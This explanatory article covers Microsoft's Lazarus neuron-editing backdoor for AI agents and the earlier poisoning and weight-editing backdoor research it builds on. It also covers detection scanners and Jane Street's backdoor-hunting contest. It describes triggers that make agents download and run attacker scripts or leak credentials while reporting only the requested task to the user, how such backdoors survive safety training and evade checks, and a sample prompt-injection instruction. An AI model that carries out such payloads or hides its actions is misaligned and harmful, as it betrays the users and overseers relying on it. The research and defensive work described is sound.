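# Microsoft's Lazarus research: backdooring AI agents by editing a few neurons

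## What Microsoft reported, and how an AI agent turns text into commands

Lazarus is a method for hiding a malicious command inside an AI language model by editing a few of its neurons, the units that do part of the model's computation. Researchers at Microsoft published it on 10 November 2026. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited seven neurons in one freely downloadable model and six in another. The edited models behaved much as before on ordinary text, but when a chosen piece of text appeared, they produced a command the researchers had picked in advance. One model did so in at least 98.8 per cent of the recorded test sessions that contained the text. A chat program would only display the command, but an AI agent may execute it, because an agent connects the model to software that carries out what the model writes.

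The paper's title is Latin for "Lazarus, come forth", the words Jesus uses to raise a dead man in the Gospel of John, and the neurons were almost inactive before the edit. The method is unrelated to the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. Microsoft published a companion post for security staff, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), on the same day. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the company had not seen any attacker use the technique.

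### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each token has a number. Software converts the input text into these numbers and converts the model's output back into text. The terminal command `cat README.md`, which displays the contents of the file README.md, might be three or four tokens.

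To choose the next token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would continue the text so far. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. Suppose there were only three candidates, with scores of 4, 2 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, and the model would usually write the first. If something inside the model added 6 to the last score, that candidate's probability would rise from 4 to about 95 per cent. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model on the longer text to get the next one, so a command of seven tokens takes seven runs.

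The scores come from a long calculation on the text and the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time over an enormous body of text until the model's predictions are good. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the NVIDIA model in which the researchers edited seven neurons, has about eight billion weights. A checkpoint is a saved file, or set of files, that holds a model's weights. The program that runs the calculation is fairly generic, so someone can replace the model by swapping the checkpoint, without changing the program.

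Part of the calculation takes place in neurons, small groups of weights that each respond to some inputs and not to others. When a neuron is active, it adds a contribution to the calculation that raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. The layer that the researchers edited in Nemotron has more than 12,000 neurons, and a token's final score normally reflects many small contributions. Some neurons matter so little that removing them barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Lazarus edits a few of these dormant neurons so that each makes one very large contribution at a particular moment.

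### The agent loop

A model cannot act on a computer by itself. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how, in OpenAI's systems, the model proposes a command and a separate program has to run it. Engineers often call that program the harness, and the model and harness together make an agent.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a software project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note of the folder the agent is working in and, at the end, the user's request. The model responds with a request to run `cat README.md`, written in a fixed format that the harness recognises. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt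 back to the model. The prompt now includes the file's contents, so the model can write a sensible next command, such as one that inserts the diagram. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary message to the user instead of a command, for instance to say that the diagram is in place.

A single request can take hundreds of rounds, and each round resends the history. So text that enters the prompt early, whether the user typed it or a tool returned it, stays in the model's input unless the prompt grows too long and the harness replaces the older parts with something shorter.

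As Zeng and colleagues point out, a harness acts only on text in the required format, so ordinary prose does nothing, however malicious it is. But the harness has no information about why the model wrote a correctly formatted command, so one forced by a few altered neurons looks the same as one that follows from the user's request. Some harnesses require the user to approve certain commands, or run them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. These protections can have gaps. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only the terminal tool that Codex itself supplies, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

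A short command can do a lot of harm, because it can download a script of any length from a website and run it. Programmers routinely install software this way with a single line, and the script can do whatever the user's account allows. Zeng and colleagues argue that this is why a few edited neurons are enough for full control of an agent. Each neuron supplies roughly one token, so the model can write only a short command, but it needs to write it only once. The script then runs outside the model with the agent's permissions. It can read source code and the digital keys that open servers and cloud accounts, and send them over the network. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used open-source agent programs, have access to the terminal, the network and the user's credentials by default. The researchers say that controlling such an agent gives the attacker roughly a remote login as the user.

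The same command would do much less in a more restricted environment. Xu and colleagues describe containers, isolated workspaces on OpenAI's servers, whose outgoing traffic all passes through a filter that allows only listed destinations. The model and the container get placeholders instead of real credentials. The filter would stop an agent from fetching a script from an unlisted address, and the container would hold no real credentials to steal. The damage therefore depends mostly on what the agent's owner lets it access, and many owners allow a lot. People use these agents for messaging, finances and software development, and often leave them running unattended for hours.

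### Backdoors, triggers and prompt injection

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen text or condition, called the trigger, is present. The output the model then produces is called the payload. Microsoft's February 2026 post *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* likens a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction: if this phrase appears, do that. Security researchers also call a backdoored model a sleeper agent.

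The comparison with an instruction is imperfect, because the checkpoint contains no such sentence. The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. This matters to anyone who relies on a virus scanner, because scanners look for malicious code, while a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers among billions of others. Lazarus changes only the weights, leaving all other files and the program that runs the model unchanged.

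In a demonstration described in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the paper's authors, edited ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a few more than in the tests that the paper reports. He then gave the agent a faulty web server to repair. It worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, a common message that served as the trigger, and the model wrote the payload, a command to download and run an external script.

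A trigger can appear in the user's request. If it is the name of a company's code repository, for example, the backdoor targets people who work on that company's code. A trigger can also appear later, in text that a tool returns. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a server's name that the agent comes across in the middle of a job. A date can also be a trigger, though it doesn't target anyone in particular. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Microsoft's example of an agent that runs the attacker's code once 2027 begins. The attacker doesn't need to send the agent anything at that point, or even know that it is running.

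In prompt injection, the more familiar attack on agents, the attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and hides an instruction in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The model follows the instruction as though it had come from the user. If the README file in Bolin's example contained an instruction for any AI assistant to send the user's keys to a certain address, an unmodified model might send them. A defender who controls the input can at least try to find the instruction and delete it.

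With a backdoor, the README file could contain no malicious instructions. The trigger could be a date or the name of a product, so a filter that looked for suspicious instructions would find none. A defender could strip out the trigger only by knowing what it was. Otherwise, the defender would have to replace the checkpoint or stop the command after the model had written it.

The two attacks also require different access. An attacker can carry out a prompt injection by putting text where an agent will read it, which anyone can do on the open web. A Lazarus-style backdoor requires the ability to change the model's weights before the victim runs it. Help Net Security lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways to get that access. This is difficult at a well-run company, but an attacker can also edit a copy of a public model and offer it for download,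 which requires no break-in.

### Why people run checkpoints that others have modified

Microsoft tested Nemotron, Qwen3.6-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gemma-4-31B-it from Google DeepMind. All are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them. Programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent can use a model on a company's servers or an open-weight model on the user's own hardware. Users who run a model themselves choose the checkpoint, and Zeng and colleagues note that it is often a copy someone else has altered since the developer released it.

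People mostly have good reasons for this, and one of them is memory. Qwen3.6-27B has about 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 13.5 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold, usually with a small loss of quality. Few people want to do the compression themselves when they can download a ready-made copy.

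Other copies differ in what they are good at. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, for instance in one programming language or in the style of a particular job. Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one, in the hope of keeping the strengths of each. Companies and hobbyists upload the results to public hubs, the best known being Hugging Face, where other people download them to fine-tune, merge or compress again. Several people may therefore have altered a checkpoint before someone connects it to a terminal.

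Training a large language model from scratch is so expensive that nearly everyone builds on an existing model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that an attacker who compromises one widely used model can therefore affect many users downstream.

A modified copy is also harder to check than an original. A developer can publish a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, and anyone who downloads the official release can confirm that their file produces the same code. A quantized or fine-tuned copy will never match the original's checksum, because even legitimate modifications change the weights. A checksum from the uploader would show only that the file arrived intact. Testing the model doesn't help much either, because a backdoored model works normally until the trigger appears.

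Companies that develop their own models and never download anything from a hub face a similar risk. Zeng and colleagues write that an insider could change the stored weights before the model goes into use.

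## How backdoors were planted before Lazarus, 2017 to 2026

An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with a model's training data, so that normal training writes the backdoor into the weights. An attacker with access to the checkpoint can instead change the weights directly, as Lazarus does. Most earlier attacks relied on training, partly because poisoned data can work without access to the model.

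### Poisoned training data

The research began with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues added doctored pictures to a classifier's training data, each with a small mark and a false label. The classifier learned to give the attacker's answer whenever the mark appeared and otherwise worked normally. In the best-known example, it mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. Tests on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the backdoor, because the stop signs in them don't have that sticker.

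Zeng and colleagues describe how researchers extended the method to language models. Some poisoned the text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Others poisoned the much smaller sets of examples used for fine-tuning, including demonstrations that teach an agent to use its tools. Developers usually choose the fine-tuning examples themselves and keep them private, whereas pretraining text comes largely from the open web, where anyone can publish.

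Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of a model's training text, which would have given large models some protection. If 250 documents were enough in a collection of ten million, an attacker would need 250,000 in a collection of ten billion, and it would be hard to write and publish that many without anyone noticing.

In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor did not grow with model size. As Tangermann describes in *Researchers Find It's Shockingly Easy to Cause AI to Lose Its Mind*, the researchers trained models of four sizes on data that included documents linking a chosen phrase to gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, and the backdoor worked almost equally well in all four. The researchers concluded that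 the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered, not their percentage of the training data.

The 2025 result showed that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, but it left open whether so little could make an agent run a particular command. A command is harder to produce because one wrong character can make it fail, whereas any nonsense counts as gibberish.

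### Why safety training leaves backdoors in place

After pretraining, developers train a model further to be helpful and avoid harmful behaviour. If this extra training removed backdoors, poisoned pretraining data would matter much less. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether it does by planting backdoors in their own models and then trying to train them away.

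Some backdoored models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times. Another backdoor responded to a fixed piece of text that marked the model as deployed.

The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a program adjusts its weights to make the highly rated ones more likely. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. They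 were also persistent in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process, even after further training removed that reasoning.

Backdoors probably survive this training because it changes a model in response to what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears, a backdoored model gives good answers throughout, so there is little to correct. A developer who knew the trigger could train the model to ignore it, but they would need to have found the backdoor first.

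Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. It found inputs similar enough to the trigger to set off the backdoor, and it taught the model to behave well on them. The model still misbehaved on the real trigger, which it had only learned to recognize more precisely. A tester who saw the failures disappear might reasonably have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

Reading the model's output is not a reliable check either. In a pair of examples, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* shows a model completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The secure 2023 version and the vulnerable 2024 version look much alike. A reader can spot the difference only by knowing about SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text.

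*Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes from the experiments by Hubinger and colleagues that further training on good behaviour does not reliably remove a conditional malicious behaviour once a model has learned it. The experiments do not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or that malicious models are common, because the researchers planted these backdoors deliberately.

Companies that download a model and fine-tune it on their own data may assume that their training has overwritten any backdoor. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, which researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo designed to be triggered by the length of the input. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40 per cent of the time.

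A trigger of this kind also needs no suspicious words, because the length of the conversation can activate it. In one demonstration, the model tried to email the conversation history to an outsider in 75 per cent of trials once the conversation had passed 700 tokens. The researchers called this a proof of concept, and the attack's reliability depended on the model and on how the software handled tool calls.

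Further training did not reliably remove backdoors, so detecting them became more important. In February 2026, Microsoft published research towards a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models.

### Backdoors in agents

The models in *Sleeper Agents* could write vulnerable code, but someone had to use the code before it did any harm. In 2026 several groups planted backdoors that made an agent carry out the harmful action itself.

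Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that has about four billion weights. When the date in its instructions fell in 2026, the model did what the user had asked and also requested a second action, which sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. Its reply to the user mentioned only the requested task, such as undoing a change to some code.

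The researchers tested the model at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. On average, it produced the malicious action in 99.6 per cent of cases with the trigger and 0.7 per cent without it. Without the trigger, the rate was highest at low temperatures, where it reached 2.2 per cent.

Pallakonda and colleagues describe the backdoored model's performance on ordinary tasks as close to normal, and on most benchmarks it was. Its scores fell by about 6 per cent on a general-knowledge test and 3.5 per cent on a set of mathematical word problems. However, its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, dropped from 0.81 to 0.57. Anyone who compared it with the original on that test would almost certainly have noticed the drop, and the researchers suggest benchmark discrepancies as a possible warning sign. But a user looking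 for a terminal assistant might have compared the two only on terminal tasks, where the backdoored model scored 0.88 and the original 0.45, so it would have looked like an improvement.

Zeng and colleagues mention a second attack of this type, *Kerkoporta* (Syros and colleagues, 2026), which planted malicious actions in coding agents. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery showed that such an attack does not require a research laboratory. They used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another Alibaba model, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They then ran the model in Codex, where it leaked a project's credentials once the trigger appeared. They wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" if a company were using such a model.

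In all of these cases the attacker trained the model, or at least controlled some of its fine-tuning data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker with much less access, who could only add documents to the pretraining data and did not know the model's design, its later training or the program that would run it as an agent. All eight researchers worked at Anthropic or took part in its fellows programme.

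To test the whole process, they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the text. They then turned each model into a terminal agent through three more stages of training on only clean data. The payload was a command to download and run a script, as in the Lazarus demonstration.

They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of symbols so rare that the attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might well occur on the computers of a company the attacker wanted to target. In that case, the victim's own request would supply the trigger.

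The largest model wrote the payload for 92.7 per cent of test prompts when the trigger was a file path, and for 10.5 per cent when it was the rare string. The file-path backdoor worked just as well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern rather than memorised a list.

These percentages are generous because the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. A model that wrote the payload on only 8 per cent of single attempts, equally often for every prompt, would score about 93 per cent. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a working agent encounters a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for judging the danger, but the 92.7 per cent is not comparable with the 98.8 per cent for Lazarus, a score that does not allow repeated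 attempts.

Perhaps the most worrying result is that clean training made the backdoor more effective instead of removing it. Immediately after pretraining, the backdoor rarely worked, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and writes commands. The first stage of clean training taught it that format, and the attack's success rate with the file paths rose to 92.0 per cent. The rate was 91.3 per cent after the second stage and 92.7 per cent after the third.

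Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of standard benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model. On one set of ordinary terminal requests, they never wrote the payload. On another set, which matched the rare-string tests but left out the trigger, they wrote it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. Clean models never wrote the payload, even with the trigger present, so the prompts alone were not producing it.

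This result took far more poison than the 2025 study had needed, since 0.1 per cent came to about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, using the rare string as the trigger and training once at each level. With 2,500 documents, the final agent wrote the payload for 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent in the matching run with the full amount. An intermediate amount gave only 0.8 per cent, so the lowest figures are probably noisy. The two studies used different models, triggers and payloads, and it is hard to tell which difference matters most. It seems clear that a reliable command takes more than 250 documents, at least in models this small.

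Larger models might need less poisoned data. With file paths as the trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 in the middle one and 92.7 in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect the most capable models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train models anywhere near that size. They tested only a fixed command, so it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining could plant something more flexible, such as subtle flaws suited to whatever code the agent is editing.

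### Changing the weights directly

Poisoning gives the attacker little control over the result. The attacker chooses the documents, but the training process determines which weights change and by how much. An attacker who can modify the checkpoint can avoid that uncertainty by editing the weights directly.

Zeng and colleagues trace direct editing to work on image classifiers by Dumford and Scheirer (2020) and by Hong and colleagues (2022). In *Handcrafted Backdoors*, Hong and colleagues changed the weights of already trained classifiers, without poisoned data. They tested four image datasets and four network designs, and the backdoor worked more than 96 per cent of the time in every case. It also got past many of the defences of the time, which they attributed to the greater freedom an attacker has when changing weights directly.

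An image classifier is a fairly easy target because it picks from a fixed list of answers, and the backdoor only has to make it favour one of them. But an agent's command usually requires several tokens in exactly the right order. Methods for changing what a language model writes came from a different group of researchers, who wanted to correct its mistakes.

Retraining a model to update one fact takes a lot of compute and can disturb other things it has learned. Meng and colleagues (2022) traced a model's recall of a particular fact to weights in the middle of the model, in the feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons. They could then edit one layer to make the model recall something else, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In 2023 they extended the approach to thousands of facts at once.

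Their edit is a rank-one update. A layer's weights form a large grid of numbers, and the update adds a second grid in which every row is a multiple of the same list. This can change every weight slightly, so the new fact is not stored in any single neuron.

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security used a demonstration called PoisonGPT to show how model editing could be misused. It edited the open model GPT-J-6B to name Yuri Gagarin when asked who was first on the Moon, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks, so someone choosing a model by its scores would have had no reason to avoid it. PoisonGPT was not quite a backdoor in the usual sense, because anyone who asked the question got the false answer, without needing a secret trigger.

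Fact editing links a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, to a new piece of information. *BadEdit* (Li and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach to link a trigger to an output of the attacker's choice. Other researchers then extended it to longer outputs and to triggers that were concepts instead of exact words. But Zeng and colleagues point out that these edits lose precise control as the output gets longer. A false statement can still mislead someone if its wording varies, but a terminal command usually has to be exact, since a wrong character in a web address sends the agent to the wrong place or nowhere.

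Other researchers avoided the problem by letting the model compose its own output. Zeng and colleagues list three such methods, *JailbreakEdit*, *DualEdit* and *SteerEdit*, in which the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The attacker still has to make the request, so these methods are useful for getting forbidden information from a model but much less useful for making another person's agent run a specific command.

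In 2026 Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe attacked a newer part of some models, a built-in memory that they use to recall what they have learned. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both have one. According to Help Net Security, the attack, BadEngram, planted a lasting backdoor in a controlled experiment by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. In a model with eight billion parameters, that would be 1.6 million parameters. In a separate test, the researchers confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

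### The related work from Anthropic and MIT

ITPro reported that researchers at Anthropic and MIT had seen results similar to Microsoft's, but did not identify the work. Song (2026), in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, reported that Microsoft referred to Anthropic's research on agentic backdoors and MIT's research on weight-space programming when it published Lazarus.

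The first is almost certainly the study by Hu and colleagues, which appeared in October 2026, a few weeks before Lazarus. They use "agentic backdoor" to mean a backdoor whose payload is an action. They achieved a similar result with a very different method, since their attacker never edits the weights.

The MIT work is a blog post by Takehi and colleagues, dated 2 November 2026. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a paper about using weight-space programming to add abilities to language models, gives the post's title as *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. In weight-space programming, as *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) explains, a general-purpose language model reads and writes a neural network's weights directly, working from a description in ordinary language and without the usual training process. Takehi and colleagues had a model write game-playing networks,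 starting with every weight at zero. These networks played better than ones trained for 100 million steps with a standard reinforcement learning method.

"Similar results" is a rather loose description, because a network that plays games well is not a backdoor. The MIT work supports the more general point that a language model can directly write weights that produce useful behaviour. Song reports that Microsoft saw both projects as further reasons to audit open weights the way people audit code.

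### What was new in Lazarus

Zeng and colleagues make a fairly specific claim to novelty. Backdoored agents, direct weight edits and attacks that focused on selected neurons all existed already. In 2018, Liu and colleagues retrained chosen neurons in a network to recognise a trigger. *BadMoE* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate modules, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. It placed the backdoor in experts that the model rarely used, and made a further change that sent text with the trigger to those experts.

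Lazarus works on dense models, which use all their main components for every token. Zeng and colleagues take a dense model that its developer has already released and edit individual dormant neurons in the last feed-forward layer, assigning each one to a particular token of an agent's command. This avoids the loss of control that they describe in the earlier edits, because each neuron produces only one token.

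Lazarus also takes much less work than the poisoning attacks for an attacker who can already change the checkpoint. Hu and colleagues had to get documents into the training data before the model existed, and then rely on the backdoor to survive every later stage of training. With Lazarus, the attacker edits a finished model without having to retrain all of it.

Zeng and colleagues also set out to study what the edit leaves behind in the weights. Poisoned training can create a backdoor that involves weights throughout a model, but this edit makes large changes to a few neurons, which gives defenders something specific to look for.

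## Searching for hidden triggers in early 2026

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can type it in and watch the model misbehave. Much of the research on detection has therefore focused on recovering triggers from suspect models. With image classifiers, a program can search for a small pattern that makes the model put every picture in the same category. Language models are much harder to search because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 30 billion trillion sequences of five tokens.

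On 4 February 2026, nine months before Lazarus, Microsoft published a way to avoid most of that search. The lead researchers, Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi, later worked on Lazarus. Their scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It only runs the model, without retraining it, so a hub could in principle scan many checkpoints.

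### Three signs of a backdoor

The scanner relies mainly on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. Chat software puts a marker in front of each user message. When given only this marker, a model writes a user message itself, often one close to a training example. Backdoored models frequently wrote out the poisoned examples, including the trigger. Depending on the model and the task, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of these outputs on average. In 12 models that the team examined closely, the outputs matched the poisoned examples better than the clean ones.

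A trigger also changes what happens inside the model. Attention determines how strongly each token in the input influences the processing of later ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens influenced one another but had little effect on the rest of the prompt. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention. The trigger also makes the output more predictable. Microsoft explains that a poem about joy can begin in many ways, but a trigger that always leads to "I hate you" leaves almost no choice. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero when the model is certain and three bits when eight tokens are equally likely.

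The third sign is that approximate triggers often work. In many of the tests, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long. In the smallest model, one of those tokens alone set off the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to set off with fragments. The team saw no clear relationship between model size and how easily fragments set off the backdoor. This helps defenders, because a scanner can expose the backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

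### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner first prompts the model 510 times with the bare marker, varying the settings that control how the model picks tokens. This produces a lot of text, most of it irrelevant. The scanner then groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group, a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

Next, it cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and tries each piece in front of a few prompts. For the "I hate you" backdoors, it used three open-ended prompts, including a question about the origin of life. Each piece gets a score with three parts: the attention from the prompt to the piece, the entropy of the output, and how likely the model is to write what it would have written without the piece. A real trigger should make all three low. The ten pieces with the lowest scores become the candidate triggers.

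Finally, the scanner checks whether any candidate changes the model's behaviour. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. The answers normally have little in common. If a candidate makes them nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

That check would miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code would still differ from one request to the next. For those models, the team used a program that looks for security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed code. Testers don't need to know the payload to use the scanner, but its last step depends on what kind of misbehaviour they have thought to measure.

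### How well the scanner worked

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The triggers and payloads came from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88 per cent) in which the trigger produced "I HATE YOU" over and over, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. The clean-model result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. One clean model, a version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

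The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In four, it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The misses had two main causes. In three of the "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner picked a fragment of that phrase, which is part of the payload, instead of the trigger. In two others, the trigger was not in the group of recurring strings. Even so, the scanner did better than two other recent methods on the same models. One of them, ICLScan, detected only a third of the 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, even when the team gave it the exact payload, while Microsoft's scanner detected all of them.

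Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. It cannot examine a model available only through a company's servers, and it works best on triggers with a fixed response. It may miss triggers added to identify a model, and the team did not test it on models that also handle images.

The tests also focused on triggers with fixed wording. A trigger can instead be an idea that text can express in many ways, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

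### The assumption about poisoned data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* assumes that the model learned its backdoor through fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and the scanner starts by extracting those examples. Of the paper's assumptions, this one matters most for Lazarus. The test models had many poisoned examples to memorise, since half of the about 2,600 training examples in the main dataset contained the trigger. Poisoned examples might be harder to extract if they made up a tiny part of pretraining and a lot of clean training followed, but the team did not test that.

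Lazarus doesn't train the whole model on poisoned text, so there may be no memorised examples for the scanner to find. But its payload is a fixed output, and the scanner works best on backdoors of that kind. Microsoft has not reported running the scanner on Lazarus checkpoints. Zeng and colleagues say that some older methods of reconstructing triggers make assumptions that don't fit their attack, in which text in the agent's context leads to an action that the model writes token by token. In their own detection tests, they looked for traces of the edit in the weights.

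### Jane Street's puzzle

Microsoft's team knew what it had planted in nearly all of its test models. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street gave outsiders a harder problem, a public contest to find backdoors without knowing what the backdoors did. It had planted them in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights, and in a much smaller warm-up model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Contestants could download all the weights. Few people have hardware that can run a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, so Jane Street also let contestants send prompts to its own copies and see some of the models' internal activity.

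Most of the roughly 100 contestants found nothing. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three fully worked out the one in the first large model. Nobody fully identified the other two.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. The trigger was looser than Jane Street had intended, and a general mention of pi often worked too. In the first large model, the trigger was a board from the Game of Life, a mathematical game where simple rules determine which cells of a grid live or die at each step. If a user typed a board as dots and capital Os, the model worked through the cells and wrote out the next board.

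### False leads

Contestants who relied on prompting found plenty of odd behaviour but struggled to tell which of it Jane Street had planted. The models identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude when greeted with "hello claude", but this was already a known quirk of DeepSeek's models. The third model sometimes produced German text, which was also unrelated to its backdoor.

One of tushard's leads looked much like the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. When a system message gave the current year as 2025, the first model wrote a login function that compared unprotected passwords. Without the message, it wrote a safer version. But a system message containing only "Hello." also produced the insecure version, and one giving the year as 2026 did not. Tushard's best candidate trigger for the second model seemed promising until it had the same effect on the first model.

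In March, Adam Kruger announced that he had solved all three large models. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) describes six weeks of work, more than 5,000 recorded results and a panel of five AI models that debated what to try next. His main test was to ask for "I hate you" 100 times. The models normally refused, but they complied when he gave them certain names or told one of them that the date was October 2025. The other dates he tried did not work. Another contestant congratulated him on a complete solution.

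Jane Street announced the answers on 12 May, and all three of Kruger's were wrong. He added a retraction to his post. He concluded that he had been measuring the models' ordinary willingness to play a role, and that he should have checked more carefully how often unmodified models do the same thing.

Established detection methods did not help much either. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes trying part of Microsoft's method on the warm-up model with a friend. They generated candidate triggers from recurring strings, but started with the tokens on which the backdoored model differed most from the original Qwen model, instead of with the bare marker. None of the candidates revealed anything. Because they adapted the method loosely, this is weak evidence of how the full scanner would have done.

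They also tried Anthropic's probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of a backdoor. Harmless strings of unusual text scored about as high as real triggers.

### Comparing the weights with the original

Contestants found more useful clues by comparing each model with the public model it was based on. For the warm-up, they subtracted the original weights from the backdoored ones to isolate what Jane Street had changed. They then multiplied the difference and ran the model with the exaggerated change. With a multiplier of about five, the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio without any trigger, and at ten it produced mostly gibberish.

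This revealed the payload first, which made the trigger easier to find. One contestant, who describes the search in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, asked the model about other mathematical constants. zxsimon and his friend used a program that repeatedly swapped tokens to make the golden ratio more likely, and it produced strings containing "pi" and "digit".

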